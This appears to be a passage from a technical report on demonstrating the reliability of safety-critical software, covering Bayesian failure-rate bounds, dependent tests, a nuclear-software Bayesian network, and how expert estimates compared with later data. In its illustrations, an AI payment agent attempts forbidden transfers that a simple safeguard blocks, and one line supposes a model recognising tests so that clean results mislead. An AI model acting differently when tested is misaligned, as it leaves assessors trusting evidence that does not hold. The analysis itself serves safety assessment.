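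Zhao and colleagues also considered what happens when a company updates its cars or moves them to another city. Suppose the old version has driven the necessary 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs 19 million more miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than a fresh assessment of the old version would take. This is because the assessor was 90% sure that the old version met the goal, but has only a belief about how the new one compares with it. A company that updates a language model every few weeks would face the same problem, and might do better to state a separate belief about each version.

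Evidence can also accumulate during a gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this as "confidence bootstrapping". A company begins with limited use, conservatively estimates the chance of getting through the next period without a failure, and expands use as the failure-free record grows. It accepts some risk early on, when few people are exposed.

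### Software that may have no faults

The limit at y disappears if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults, which would make p zero. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that p is at most 1 in 10,000, and that this 95% includes a 50% probability of no faults. After 3,000 clean tests, the worst-case mean is about 1 in 21,000. Without the 50% probability of no faults, it could not go below 1 in 10,000.

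The worst-case mean continues to fall with more tests, but the 2011 formula is too optimistic for long runs. After 30,000 clean tests, the formula gives about 1 in 200,000 because it leaves the middle 45% of the probability at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Salako and Muhammad's later theorem requires moving that 45% to about 1 in 24,000, which gives a worst-case mean of about 1 in 110,000. The mean is higher because systems with this lower failure rate are much more likely to have passed all the tests.

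Freedom from faults is also a more natural claim for a system that must never fail in its lifetime. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, point out that 99% confidence of surviving 100 demands requires a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000, and surviving 10,000 demands requires about 1 in a million. An assessor who is 99% sure that the software has no faults can be 99% confident that it will survive any number of demands. If the assessor is only 90% sure that there are no faults and assumes nothing else, then after a failure-free period of any length, the chance of another equally long is at least 97%, compared with 50% when starting from near-ignorance.

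The idea is particularly useful when a simple safeguard backs up a complex system. Take an AI agent that makes payments, with a few lines of ordinary code that block any transfer over $1,000. Tests show that the agent attempts a forbidden transfer in 1 task in 500, and engineers are 99% sure that the blocking code has no faults. The probability that a forbidden transfer goes through is then at most

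1/500 × 1/100 = 1 in 50,000

The engineers can multiply the two figures without assuming that failures are independent, because the calculation already assumes the worst case, in which code with any fault fails every time the agent does. Their doubts about the figures add up, so if they are 95% sure of each figure, they can be at least 90% sure of the product.

Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable saying that a very simple program might be completely right than saying that a complex one has faults but almost never fails. An engineer can read every line of the blocking code and perhaps prove that it meets its specification, but nobody can write a complete specification of a good answer from a language model, let alone prove that the model meets it. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, similarly exclude driverless-car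 software because it relies on imperfect machine learning to do a complex task. A chatbot's developers have usually seen it make mistakes already, and one genuine failure reduces the probability that it has no faults to zero.

### When the tests are not independent

All of these results assume that tests are independent, which an assessor may think is probable but not certain. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found a way to include that doubt. They used a model by Klotz with two unknowns, the failure probability p and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. The tests are independent if λ equals p, and failures come in clusters if λ is higher. If λ is 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test.

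The last case is the dangerous one because a system with p = 1 in 1,000 and λ = 1 passes any number of tests with probability 99.9%, so a clean run provides almost no evidence against this case. It could happen if all the test conversations were easier than real ones, if the grader could not recognise the failures, or if the model recognised every test.

The table shows the effect for the AI system. The assessor is again 95% sure that p is below 1 in 10,000 and wants to claim 1 in 1,000. The last column assumes a 1% chance that the results are positively dependent.

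| Clean tests | Confidence in 1 in 1,000 if tests are certainly independent | With a 1% doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97.2% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

For the 3,000 conversations the developers ran, the doubt about independence lowers confidence only slightly. This correction is milder than counting each template as one test, but the assessor must be able to justify the 1%. As the number of tests without failure grows further, confidence peaks and then falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao proved that this must happen whenever the assessor allows any chance of positive dependence and rules out freedom from faults. The least favourable prior allows only two explanations for a long run without failures. A system with independent results that fails once in 10,000 conversations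 would be extremely unlikely to pass 100,000 tests, whereas a system with perfectly dependent results would be very likely to pass them all.

Confidence falls because the assessor has said too little about how good the system might be, not because testing has made the system less safe. If the assessor can also defend a 50% chance that p is below 1 in a million, confidence after 100,000 clean tests is about 98%. Believing that the system may have no faults has a similar effect, and confidence then never falls as clean tests accumulate.

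A record with a few failures can also support more confidence than a record with none. If λ were 1, the system could not pass some tests and fail others, so a single failure among many successes rules out perfect dependence. The least favourable prior then moves to strong but imperfect dependence, which a long run of later successes makes unlikely. In Salako and Zhao's driverless-car example, confidence eventually approaches certainty if there have been some failures but falls to zero if there have been none. Each failure still greatly increases the number of successes needed, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones. If the assessor began with too much belief in dependence, even unlimited successes may not be enough.

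The failures provide evidence that the test can detect them. An assessor can get some of that evidence more easily by planting errors, but planted errors would not show that the test conversations are as hard as real ones.

Small doubts about independence can matter a lot when the claim is ambitious. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests and the assessor wants a 99% bound on p. The bound is about 1 in 21,000 if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, but 1 in 10 if there is a 0.35% chance of positive dependence. Their model links each test only to the one before and assumes that the strength of the link never changes, so it cannot represent an update that introduces a fault halfway through.

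### Where the beliefs come from

The main objection to conservative Bayesian inference is that it leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved. The assessor no longer has to specify a whole prior distribution, but still needs a reason for being 95% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Salako and Muhammad accept that the few remaining beliefs strongly influence the answer for very ambitious targets, and they regard the best way to obtain those beliefs as an open question.

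The researchers reply that people can at least check a single belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with earlier systems that passed the same kind of verification and finding the fraction that proved as good as claimed after long use. The assessor would lower that fraction somewhat to allow for poor records, and might raise it after successful simulations. For driverless cars, they expect the strongest support to come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop. They do not accept a falling rate of takeovers by human safety drivers as direct evidence of safety, because any update can break the trend.

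Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) likewise recommend studying how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong, separately for each kind of system. They would combine this with strict monitoring in use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, instead calculate confidence from the structure of the safety argument. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but someone still has to judge the individual claims.

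Strigini also recommends "backup claims", which bound the failure probability in case the main claim is wrong. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that an AI system fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 conversations, and certain that it fails in no more than 1 in 100. Before any tests, the backup claim lowers the worst-case mean failure probability from 5% to about 0.06%. After roughly 100 tests without a failure, it no longer helps, because the tests have already made failure probabilities above 1 in 100 implausible. Backup claims are therefore most valuable for systems that nobody can test much before release.

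This reply is convincing for developers with a long and well-measured record. If ten earlier releases of the AI system all met the target of 1 in 10,000, the rule used earlier for a development method gives the next release a 92% chance of meeting it. After 3,000 clean test conversations, the worst-case mean is 1.1 in 10,000, the same as for an assessor who was 95% sure. But confirming that all ten releases met the target would take 30,000 clean conversations each, or 300,000 in total, a hundred times as many as the developers tested this time.

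## A complete case: nuclear protection software

A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement such as pressure passes a set limit. Many nuclear plants are replacing analogue protection equipment with software, and their risk assessments need the probability that the software will fail on a demand. The NRC's *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2018) estimates this probability from the quality of the work that went into the software. Brookhaven National Laboratory and several Korean institutions built the model, with advice from Littlewood and Strigini. The paper applies it to LOCS, which controls and protects an experimental loop at a test reactor in Idaho, and to the prototype of a Korean protection system, IDiPS-RPS.

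A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which depend on which. Each quantity has a table that gives its probabilities for each combination of values of the quantities with arrows pointing to it. When an analyst observes one quantity, they use Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the others.

### From development quality to faults

The network divides development into five phases, from requirements to installation. In each phase, the quality of the development work and the quality of an independent team's checks can each be low, medium or high. Medium means that the team responsible did everything the standards require, low means that it did some of it badly or not at all, and high means that it did useful extra work. Nobody can observe these qualities directly, so the network estimates them from an expert's scores for 125 items of work, such as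 hazard analyses and test plans.

Development quality determines how many faults the developers introduce per function point, a unit of software size based on what a program does. The quality of the checks determines the chance of finding each fault. At the end of a phase,

faults left = old faults × (1 − chance of finding an old fault) + new faults × (1 − chance of finding a new fault)

The table shows the average numbers for a program of 50 function points with medium quality throughout.

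| Phase | Old faults | Old faults found | New faults | New faults found | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 0 | 0 | 19.7 | 15.6 | 4.1 |
| Design | 4.1 | 1.9 | 42.6 | 33.8 | 11.0 |
| Implementation | 11.0 | 5.3 | 49.5 | 41.5 | 13.7 |
| Testing | 13.7 | 9.6 | 19.9 | 14.5 | 9.5 |
| Installation | 9.5 | 6.6 | 12.6 | 10.1 | 5.3 |

The developers introduce about 144 faults, and the checks remove all but five.

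According to these averages, a fault left over from the requirements phase has only about a 2.5% chance of surviving the four later phases, so better work on requirements hardly changes the result. This is hard to believe, because later teams check the design, the code and the tests against the same requirements, and may never notice if those requirements omit a plant condition that nobody anticipated.

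### Why the tables are hard to fill

The size of the probability tables depends on the direction of the arrows. The requirements phase has twelve scores for development work, each with three possible values. If the arrows ran from the scores to development quality, the table for quality would need a row for every combination of scores, or 3^12 = 531,441 rows. The researchers instead drew the arrows from quality to the scores, so each score needs only nine probabilities, one for each possible score at each level of quality, and the twelve scores need 108 in total.

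Even so, each expert had to provide 1,125 probabilities for the 125 scores, as well as the estimates about faults. *Bayesian Belief Network Model Quantification Using Distribution-Based Node Probability* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) notes that earlier networks for safety software, including those by Fenton and Neil and by Littlewood and Wright, also relied on experts for such numbers. Most studies entered a single value in each cell, which hides any disagreement among experts.

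The drawback of the smaller tables is that they treat the scores as independent once the quality is known. Suppose a low score is three times as likely when quality is low as when it is medium, and a medium score is twice as likely when quality is medium as when it is low. Nine low scores and seven medium ones then multiply the odds of low rather than medium quality by 3^9/2^7, or about 154. The checks on the design of LOCS received those scores, and the network calculated a 99% probability that their quality was low. But one person gave all 16 scores, so a single bad impression could have lowered many of them. Some of the experts who reviewed the network warned that items of work within a phase can affect one another. The researchers agreed, but they thought the effects were weak and left them out for simplicity.

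### Three rounds of experts

In the first round, thirteen experts in software development and checking reviewed the structure of the network. They generally agreed that the quality of development can help predict the probability of failure. Several pointed out that checks aimed at the current phase are less likely to catch faults from earlier phases, so the researchers gave those faults a separate probability of being found. Others wanted to include the quality of the staff, but the researchers thought the existing scores already reflected it.

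Seven experts from different organisations, all with experience of nuclear software, supplied the numbers in the second round, but only two completed the questionnaire. Some of the others gave single values instead of ranges, or answered only for medium quality. Two experts thought that installation neither added nor removed faults.

In the third round, a different expert scored each system. The LOCS expert was a user of the system, and the IDiPS-RPS expert had helped develop that system and had taken part in both earlier rounds.

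The second-round experts disagreed widely. They estimated how many faults per function point developers of medium quality introduce in the requirements phase, and their five medians ranged from 0.012 to 4.0, a factor of more than 300. Three experts put the chance that high-quality checks would find an old fault at 75% to 85%, while the other two put it at 12% and 30%.

The researchers merged these answers by fitting a bell curve to each expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, drawing random values from all the curves, and fitting one smooth distribution to the draws. Lee and colleagues treat the spread of this distribution as variation between real software systems. But the experts who answered 0.012 and 4.0 were both asked about typical software, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. A single smooth curve also hides that the experts split into two groups on old faults. Putting each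 group's average chances into the table above leaves about 3.8 faults for the optimists and about 9.5 for the pessimists.

The researchers then updated the experts' numbers with data. A handbook of American software projects gave an average of 6 faults per function point for organisations that the researchers classed as medium, with 93% removed before delivery. The researchers did not know how many projects these figures came from, so they counted them as one observation. They also used the 93% as the chance of finding a new fault in a single phase, although it describes the whole development process.

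Fault reports from the two example systems, 33 for IDiPS-RPS and 9 for LOCS, then lowered the expected fault densities at medium quality by 31% to 60%. This was a sensible use of scarce data, but it means the reports can't also be an independent check on the estimates for the two systems.

### What operating experience contributes

To turn faults into failures, the network uses the formula

failure probability = number of faults × failure probability per fault

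The researchers estimated the second factor from the record of digital protection systems in service. The last column of the table gives the zero-failure bound for each system.

| System | Demands | Failures | 95% upper bound on failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core protection calculators, US | 113 | 0 | 1 in 38 |
| Eagle 21, US | about 459 | 0 | 1 in 150 |
| SPIN 1300, France | about 500 | 0 | 1 in 170 |
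| Korean plants | 25 | 0 | 1 in 9 |
| TELEPERM XS, worldwide (vendor figure) | 3,360 | 0 | 1 in 1,100 |

Three-quarters of the demands come from the vendor's figure for TELEPERM XS. Some of the other counts are rough. For Eagle 21, the researchers took the 1,845 unplanned shutdowns at all Westinghouse plants, assumed they were evenly spread, and assigned 377 to the plants with that system. They added 82 from later reports. The counts for the five systems add up to 4,457, but the NRC gives a total of 4,957. The difference equals the 500 French shutdowns, which appear to have been counted twice.

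If all five systems had the same failure probability, 4,457 demands without a failure would put it below about 1 in 1,500 with 95% confidence. The record can't show how far below, and it may not reveal faults that have not yet caused a failure. For example, one event report described a hidden design error in how the core protection calculators handled failed sensors, but the calculators had not failed to shut down a reactor.

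The only failure the researchers found was at the Turkey Point plant in Florida in 1994, when a system that controls the loading of emergency diesel generators failed during a test. Nobody knew how many demands such systems had met, so the researchers left this failure out when they fitted a log-normal distribution to the record. The distribution has a mean of 5.5 failures per 10,000 demands and a 90% range from about 1 in 1.8 million to 1 in 700. With no failures in any of the five groups, the data provide very little information about how much the systems differ, so the width of this range must come largely from the analysts' assumptions.

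The researchers took the program in the first table, which had 5.3 remaining faults, as typical of these systems. They divided the failure probability by the number of faults to get an average of about 1 in 10,000 per fault.

### The results for the two systems

| | LOCS | IDiPS-RPS prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Size in function points | 41 | 56 |
| Average number of faults left | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| Mean failures per 100,000 demands | 60 | 95 |
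| Median | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 95th percentile | 142 | 239 |

The means are 50 to 70 times the medians because they come mostly from a small chance of a very high failure probability. The NRC warns that the figures only demonstrate the method and are unsuitable for regulatory decisions.

The operating record, not the experts, sets the overall level of these estimates. The network determines only how a system compares with the typical one. If every expert had given fault densities ten times higher, the typical program and both example systems would have ten times as many faults, but the failure probability per fault would be ten times lower, so the final answers would be the same.

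It finds little difference between IDiPS-RPS and LOCS. IDiPS-RPS has 64% more faults but is also 37% larger, so it has only about 20% more faults per function point. Scoring development quality therefore changed the estimate much less than the disagreement between the two groups of experts did. Uncertainty about size has an even larger effect. The researchers estimated the size of IDiPS-RPS from its lines of code, and the plausible range of 42 to 120 function points gives an estimate of 7 to 30 faults.

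Multiplying by an average per fault is also questionable because, as one reviewer pointed out, some faults cause failures far more often than others. The NRC cites an experiment with radar-tracking software in which the failure rates of individual faults differed by orders of magnitude. The IBM data described earlier show the same pattern. We therefore can't infer much about reliability from a count of faults unless we also know which faults remain. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) has proposed a method that still uses development quality but links software faults to the kinds of failure they could cause.

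### Ten thousand tests of the same system

Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues tested LOCS directly in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (2017). They took accident sequences from the reactor's risk assessment and used a physical model to simulate the pressure, temperature and flow in each. An automated platform fed the simulated signals to LOCS and recorded whether it ordered a shutdown. Using sequences from the risk assessment gave the test an operational profile, but the test could not include accidents that the assessment had missed.

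None of the 10,000 test cases triggered a software fault. One apparent failure did not recur when the team repeated the test, and they attributed it to the test equipment. Some shutdowns came early or late, probably because of inaccurate input and output modules. With no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 3 in 10,000. If we count the apparent failure, the bound rises to 4.7 in 10,000, so testers should decide how to count such cases before they start.

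A system with a failure probability of 6 in 10,000, the network's mean for LOCS, would pass all 10,000 tests only about 0.2% of the time. But the test results are still consistent with the network's distribution as a whole, because most of it lies at much lower values.

We can also use the network as a prior for the tests. Suppose LOCS has six faults and the network is right about the distribution of failure probability per fault. Updating on the test results with Bayes' theorem then lowers the mean failure probability from about 6 in 10,000 to about 1 in 40,000. The new 95th percentile is about 1 in 10,000, compared with a bound of 3 in 10,000 from the tests alone. But this improvement comes mainly from the weight that the log-normal distribution gives to very low failure probabilities, and neither the operating record nor the experts' scores for LOCS can justify that weight. An assessor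 who had to defend a number would do better to use the bound from the tests alone.

### Which links would survive for a learned model

Every AI product includes some ordinary software, such as filters, payment limits and the code that routes queries. These parts have requirements and designs, so a network of this kind could apply to them. For the language model itself, the network's reasoning fails at the step that involves the number of faults.

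An engineer can usually find a fault in a program, correct it and confirm the fix. A language model's wrong answer rarely has a single cause to fix, and retraining the model to prevent that answer may change its answers to other questions. Language models also have no obvious unit of size. The network assumes that larger programs contain more faults, but language models with more parameters often make fewer mistakes.

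The link between checking for faults and removing them is also weaker. Safety training may stop a model from failing on the testers' prompts but not on similar ones. Angell and colleagues' results for reworded requests show how much this could matter.

A developer could leave out faults altogether and relate the quality of the work directly to the failure rate. This would require evidence that good work leads to fewer failures in use, and the evidence so far is thin:

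- **Training data.** AI developers have no equivalent of the handbook's fault densities, which would tell them how much a given improvement in the data reduces serious errors.
- **Evaluation.** Two models with similar scores on a standard test can have very different failure rates, as Broadwater found.
- **Safety training.** Better risk scores after training may not mean a safer model, as Schwarzer and Niekum warned.

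The scores would also need a fixed meaning. The NRC's researchers could assume that licensed software was of medium quality because a regulator had reviewed it against detailed standards. A score of "medium" for safety training has no such reference point.

AI developers do have a large advantage in collecting outcomes. The Korean plants had 12 real shutdowns in 37 reactor-years. At that rate, reaching the 30,000 demands needed to support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would take over 90,000 reactor-years. A chatbot with a million conversations a day has 30,000 conversations in about 43 minutes, although reviewers would need far longer to check them.

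Suppose that good development halves the failure rate, while other differences between releases typically change it by a factor of three in either direction. A study would need about 40 releases with good development and 40 with poor development to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. Few companies have that many comparable releases, so several companies would have to pool their records.

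## How engineers' estimates have compared with later data

Researchers have checked engineers' estimates by scoring experts on calibration questions, comparing estimates with existing records of similar equipment, and comparing predictions with later field data. Only the last method can test the estimates that people relied on, and few such comparisons exist.

| Check | What it can show | Cases |
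|---|---|---|
| Calibration questions | Whether experts' ranges are too narrow on related facts | Spacecraft, a military aircraft |
| Existing records | Whether estimates match similar equipment | Reactor repair times |
| Later field data | Whether the estimate was right for this system | An embankment, two underwater vehicles, core melts, the Space Shuttle |

### Calibration questions about spacecraft and aircraft

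Most of the evidence comes from calibration questions, including those in the 49 Classical Model studies described earlier. In an older study by Cooke, which Winkler and colleagues summarise, ten experts answered eight questions about the reliability of space systems and similar equipment. Cooke chose questions for which the experts would not have had access to the data. If the experts' 90% ranges had been accurate, the true value would have fallen outside about 8 of the 80 ranges, but it fell outside 35.

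Experts in neighbouring fields can differ greatly in how well calibrated they are. Cooke also asked atmospheric scientists to predict the results of field experiments. All eleven experts on how airborne material disperses failed a test of calibration, although Cooke warned that the test was too harsh because their answers were not independent. Three of the four experts on how much material settles on the ground were well calibrated. A correction for overconfidence measured on one group may therefore be wrong for another.

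Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, describe a 2017 Australian defence study. The Department of Defence wanted to predict how many aircraft of a new type, which the researchers call the Skua, it would lose over the life of the fleet. Australian forces had never flown it, so analysts started from losses elsewhere and asked experts how Australian conditions would affect those losses. The experts answered 17 questions about the Skua and 15 calibration questions.

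Two of the calibration questions turned out to ask for the same quantity, which left 14. Of the 20 experts who finished, 11 had looked at or already knew some of the sources for the answers. Some had followed links in the questionnaire, which they took for background reading. The scores therefore come from only nine people.

The average expert's 90% ranges contained the true value for 5 of the 14 questions, or 36%. Pooling the nine experts' distributions with equal weights raised this to 13 of 14, or 93%. Much of the improvement came from wider ranges, since the pooled ranges were about twice as wide as a typical expert's. The 93% is also imprecise because there were only 14 questions. A pool whose ranges contained the true value 70% of the time would do at least this well in about 1 in 20 sets of 14 questions.

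The workshop discussion helped individual experts more than the pool. Eight of the nine experts improved, typically by two or three more correct ranges, but six still failed the Classical Model's test of accuracy. The pool had 13 of 14 ranges correct both before and after the discussion. Weighting the experts by performance narrowed the pooled ranges without losing any correct answers, but the researchers scored the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. After the discussion, two of the four weighting schemes scored worse than equal weights.

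This study is the source of the 36% used earlier to widen a prior by a factor of 3.5. Almost all of its calibration questions were about past events with published answers, so it does not show how accurate the experts were about the Skua. For each question about the Skua, the experts estimated how many aircraft Australia would lose if it differed from a foreign air force in one respect, such as the inexperience of its crews. The real fleets will differ in many respects at once, so later losses will not easily show how accurate those estimates were.

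### Repair times in reactor records

Reactor risk assessments require estimates of how long components will be out of service for maintenance. Mosleh and colleagues compared experts' distributions for these times with the operating histories of power plants. Winkler and colleagues report that 11 of the 12 average times the experts gave were within a factor of four of the recorded averages. Nine of the 12 were too long, which is the safer mistake for a risk assessment. But if each estimate were equally likely to be too long or too short, nine or more of the 12 would be too long about 7% of the time by chance.

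This is a good result, though repair times are easier to judge than rare failures because engineers see many repairs and learn how long each one took. Even so, Winkler and colleagues cite a study by Kidd in which engineers considerably underestimated the time needed to repair generators.

The experts in Mosleh and colleagues' comparison also underestimated how much average repair times varied between plants and components. Suppose experts correctly say that a pump takes 10 hours to repair on average, but think that nearly all plants take between 5 and 20 hours. If some plants take 50 hours, a risk assessment for one of them could underestimate the pump's downtime by a factor of five. An analyst who used the experts' distribution as a prior for a new plant would have the same problem, because the prior would be centred correctly but too narrow.

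Pickard, Lowe and Garrick's *Methods for the elicitation and use of expert opinion in risk assessment*, a review of reactor practice, examined five case studies, including one on component failure rates and maintenance data. It found evidence that expert opinion can work well in practice, but most applications relied on the experts' common sense instead of on people trained in elicitation.

### A prediction about an embankment

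In an example closer to a real forecast, experts predicted how much more fill a highway embankment could take before it failed. The embankment was being built across tidal marshes north of Boston, and the experts had geological data, the results of test drilling, and measurements from before and during part of the filling. It failed after another 18.7 feet of fill. According to Winkler and colleagues' summary, four of the seven experts gave 95% ranges that did not include this figure.

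Because all seven experts may have misjudged the same clay in the same way, their answers to this one question provide less evidence than one expert's answers to seven different questions would. Still, the experts were overconfident even with detailed measurements of the actual structure.

### Underwater vehicle faults that came back

The ISE Explorer is an underwater vehicle that travels untethered under Arctic sea ice, where its operators may never recover it if it fails. In January 2010, five of its most experienced users and developers met in Halifax, Canada, to assess 54 faults found during trials in safer conditions. Using the SHELF protocol, they agreed on the probability that each fault would lead to the loss of the vehicle under ice. They then agreed on a single probability that the engineers' planned fix would work.

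The risk model combines the two:

chance of loss after the fix = chance of loss from the fault × (1 − probability that the fix works)

For example, if a fault has a 10% chance of causing a loss and the fix has an 80% chance of working, the remaining chance of a loss is 2%. The analysts combined the faults to estimate the risk of losing the vehicle over a given distance. For six missions under ice, allowing for the fixes lowered the estimated risk by 11% to 24%, which could determine whether a mission went ahead.

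Brito, Griffiths and colleagues (2012), in *A Behavioral probabilistic risk assessment framework for managing autonomous underwater vehicle deployments*, report that the largest error between the predicted and actual risk in the Arctic was 9%. The vehicle survived the Arctic missions, so the actual risk cannot be a measured frequency of losses. A second workshop assessed the new faults, so the 9% figure seems to depend partly on the experts' own judgments about how dangerous those faults were, which would make it weaker support for their predictions.

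Whether a fault comes back is easier to check. Brito and Dawson (2020), in *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments*, compared the experts' probabilities with 20 later missions by two identical vehicles. The table groups the 45 faults they list by the probability that the fix would work. The third column gives the sum of the experts' probabilities that each fix would fail.

| Judged probability that the fix would work | Faults | Expected number not fixed | Faults that recurred |
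|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 22 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 8 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 11 | 5.6 | 3 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 4 | 3.9 | 2 |
| Total | 45 | 12.6 | 5 |

The experts were good at predicting which faults would recur. All five recurring faults were among the 15 to which they had given a probability of 0.5 or lower. If faults had recurred at random, the probability of this would have been about 1 in 400. However, the mission records match two of the five faults to the same new incident on each of three missions, and counting those two as one fault raises the probability to about 1 in 140.

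It is harder to tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low overall. Five faults recurred, far fewer than the 12.6 that the experts expected to remain, but an unfixed fault may not recur within 20 missions. Of the four faults that the experts thought almost certain to remain, only two recurred. If other unfixed faults were equally likely to recur, five recurrences would suggest about ten unfixed faults, which is not far from 12.6. This is only a rough check because there were so few faults.

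Brito and Dawson are less favourable to the experts. They conclude that the judgments alone could not predict whether a fault would recur, and that the effort spent on the fix also mattered. In their model, the log odds that a fault stays away on a given mission are

6.67 × probability that the fix works + 0.865 × effort

plus random noise. Ignoring the noise, a fault with a fix probability of 0.5 and no effort has about a 50% chance of staying away for all 20 missions. With an effort score of 4, the chance is about 98%. (The paper gives the unit of effort as person-months, but one fix has a score of 320, so hours seem more likely.)

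The raw data show the same pattern. Six faults had both a fix probability of 0.5 or lower and an effort score of 4 or lower. Five of these recurred, while none of the other 39 faults did.

The experts gave the effort scores at a workshop in July 2011, after the missions, so the scores were not predictions. The scores may also reflect whether engineers understood the faults. The experts said that four of the five recurring faults had turned out not to be understood, and engineers may have spent little time on those because they did not know what to fix. Brito and Dawson also write that the experts tended to underestimate the risks, but the table does not clearly support this.

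### A second underwater vehicle, and a mistaken test

In June 2012, five experts assessed another vehicle, the Nereid-UI, before its first mission. *On the Reliability of Experts' Assessments* (Brito and Chang, 2018) describes the fault tree for travel under ice, which contained 113 ways to fail. The experts often disagreed widely. For example, the optimists' average estimate of the chance that the thruster would fail on a 20-hour mission was 0.2%, while the pessimists' was 27%.

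Brito and Chang calculated one overall risk from the optimistic answers and another from the pessimistic ones. They converted both to the risk for a five-hour mission by assuming a constant failure rate, then compared them with 16 missions between 2014 and 2016. The operators launched and recovered the vehicle on 15 of the 16. The other mission, which Brito and Chang list with no time under water, ended because of a software configuration error.

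| | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss on a 20-hour mission | 55% | 91% |
| Chance of loss on a five-hour mission | 18% | 45% |
| Expected successes in 16 five-hour missions | 13 | 9 |
| Chance of at least 15 successes | 19% | 0.1% |

The optimists' estimate is closer to the 15 observed successes. Brito and Chang concluded that the pessimists were more reliable because Brito and Chang mistakenly used 6 as the observed number of successes. They got 6 by calculating that a vehicle with a success rate of 15/16 has a 38% chance of succeeding exactly 15 times in 16 missions, then multiplying that chance by 16. The result is how many times we would expect to see exactly 15 successes if the whole series of 16 missions were repeated 16 times. Using the correct figure of 15 reverses their conclusion.

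Even the optimists may have overestimated the risk. The vehicle was never lost in about 55 hours of missions. At the optimists' failure rate, the operators should have expected about two losses in that time and had an 11% chance of avoiding any. At the pessimists' rate, they should have expected between six and seven losses and had about a 1 in 700 chance of avoiding any. But the estimates were for travel under ice, and at least four missions were half-hour tests of launch and recovery, so the comparison is unfair to both groups.

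The pessimistic model may not represent any real expert's opinion. Brito and Chang divided the experts into optimists and pessimists separately for each failure, so the same person could be an optimist about the depth sensor and a pessimist about the thruster. Combining the pessimistic answers for all the failures may therefore produce a higher risk estimate than any of the five experts would have given.

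### Core melts since 1975

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its record included no core melts at commercial reactors, so the estimate depended on fault trees, component data and judgment.

The NRC asked a group that included critics and defenders of the study to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed fault trees and event trees but were "certain that the error bands are understated". They blamed inadequate data, poor statistics, and the study's treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components. They could not say how much wider the bands should be, or whether the central estimate was too high or too low.

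Some errors in the study made reactors look safer than they were, and others made them look more dangerous. The analysts could not be sure they had included every important accident, but they also gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as operators had done in a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Lewis and colleagues found no way to weigh these errors against each other.

One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give high confidence in a core-melt probability well below the limit set by experience. The review counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors. With no core melts, the limit (the zero-failure bound) is about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, so almost all of the difference had to come from its models and judgments. Adding 2,000 reactor-years from naval vessels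 would have lowered the bound to about 1 in 770, but Lewis and colleagues questioned whether that experience applied.

In March 1979, six months after the review, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in the first 500 reactor-years would have been only 2.5%. A test of the estimate that spring, at the usual 5% threshold, would have rejected it.

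There has not been another core melt at an American commercial power plant since then. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years, roughly the American total so far, is 22%, so the same test would no longer reject the estimate. But one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000, so the record does not confirm the estimate either. The record also combines reactors from before the accident with ones that owners and regulators improved because of it.

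The answer also depends on how analysts count related failures. In 2011, a tsunami led to core melts in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so we would expect about one core melt at the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. If we count Three Mile Island and the three Fukushima melts as four independent events, the chance of at least four is about 2%. If we count Fukushima as one accident, the chance of at least two is 26%. The study estimated the risk for American plants, so it could be right about those even if it was wrong about a Japanese plant on a coast exposed to tsunamis.

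The study's ranking of accidents has held up better than its error bands. Lewis and colleagues noted that it had identified small coolant leaks and human errors as important risks, and complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. At Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through a valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. This supports Lewis and colleagues' view that such studies are more useful for comparing accidents than for estimating their absolute probabilities.

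### The Space Shuttle

Engineers' and managers' estimates of the Space Shuttle's failure rate were so far apart that its flight record was enough to distinguish between them. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lowest from managers.

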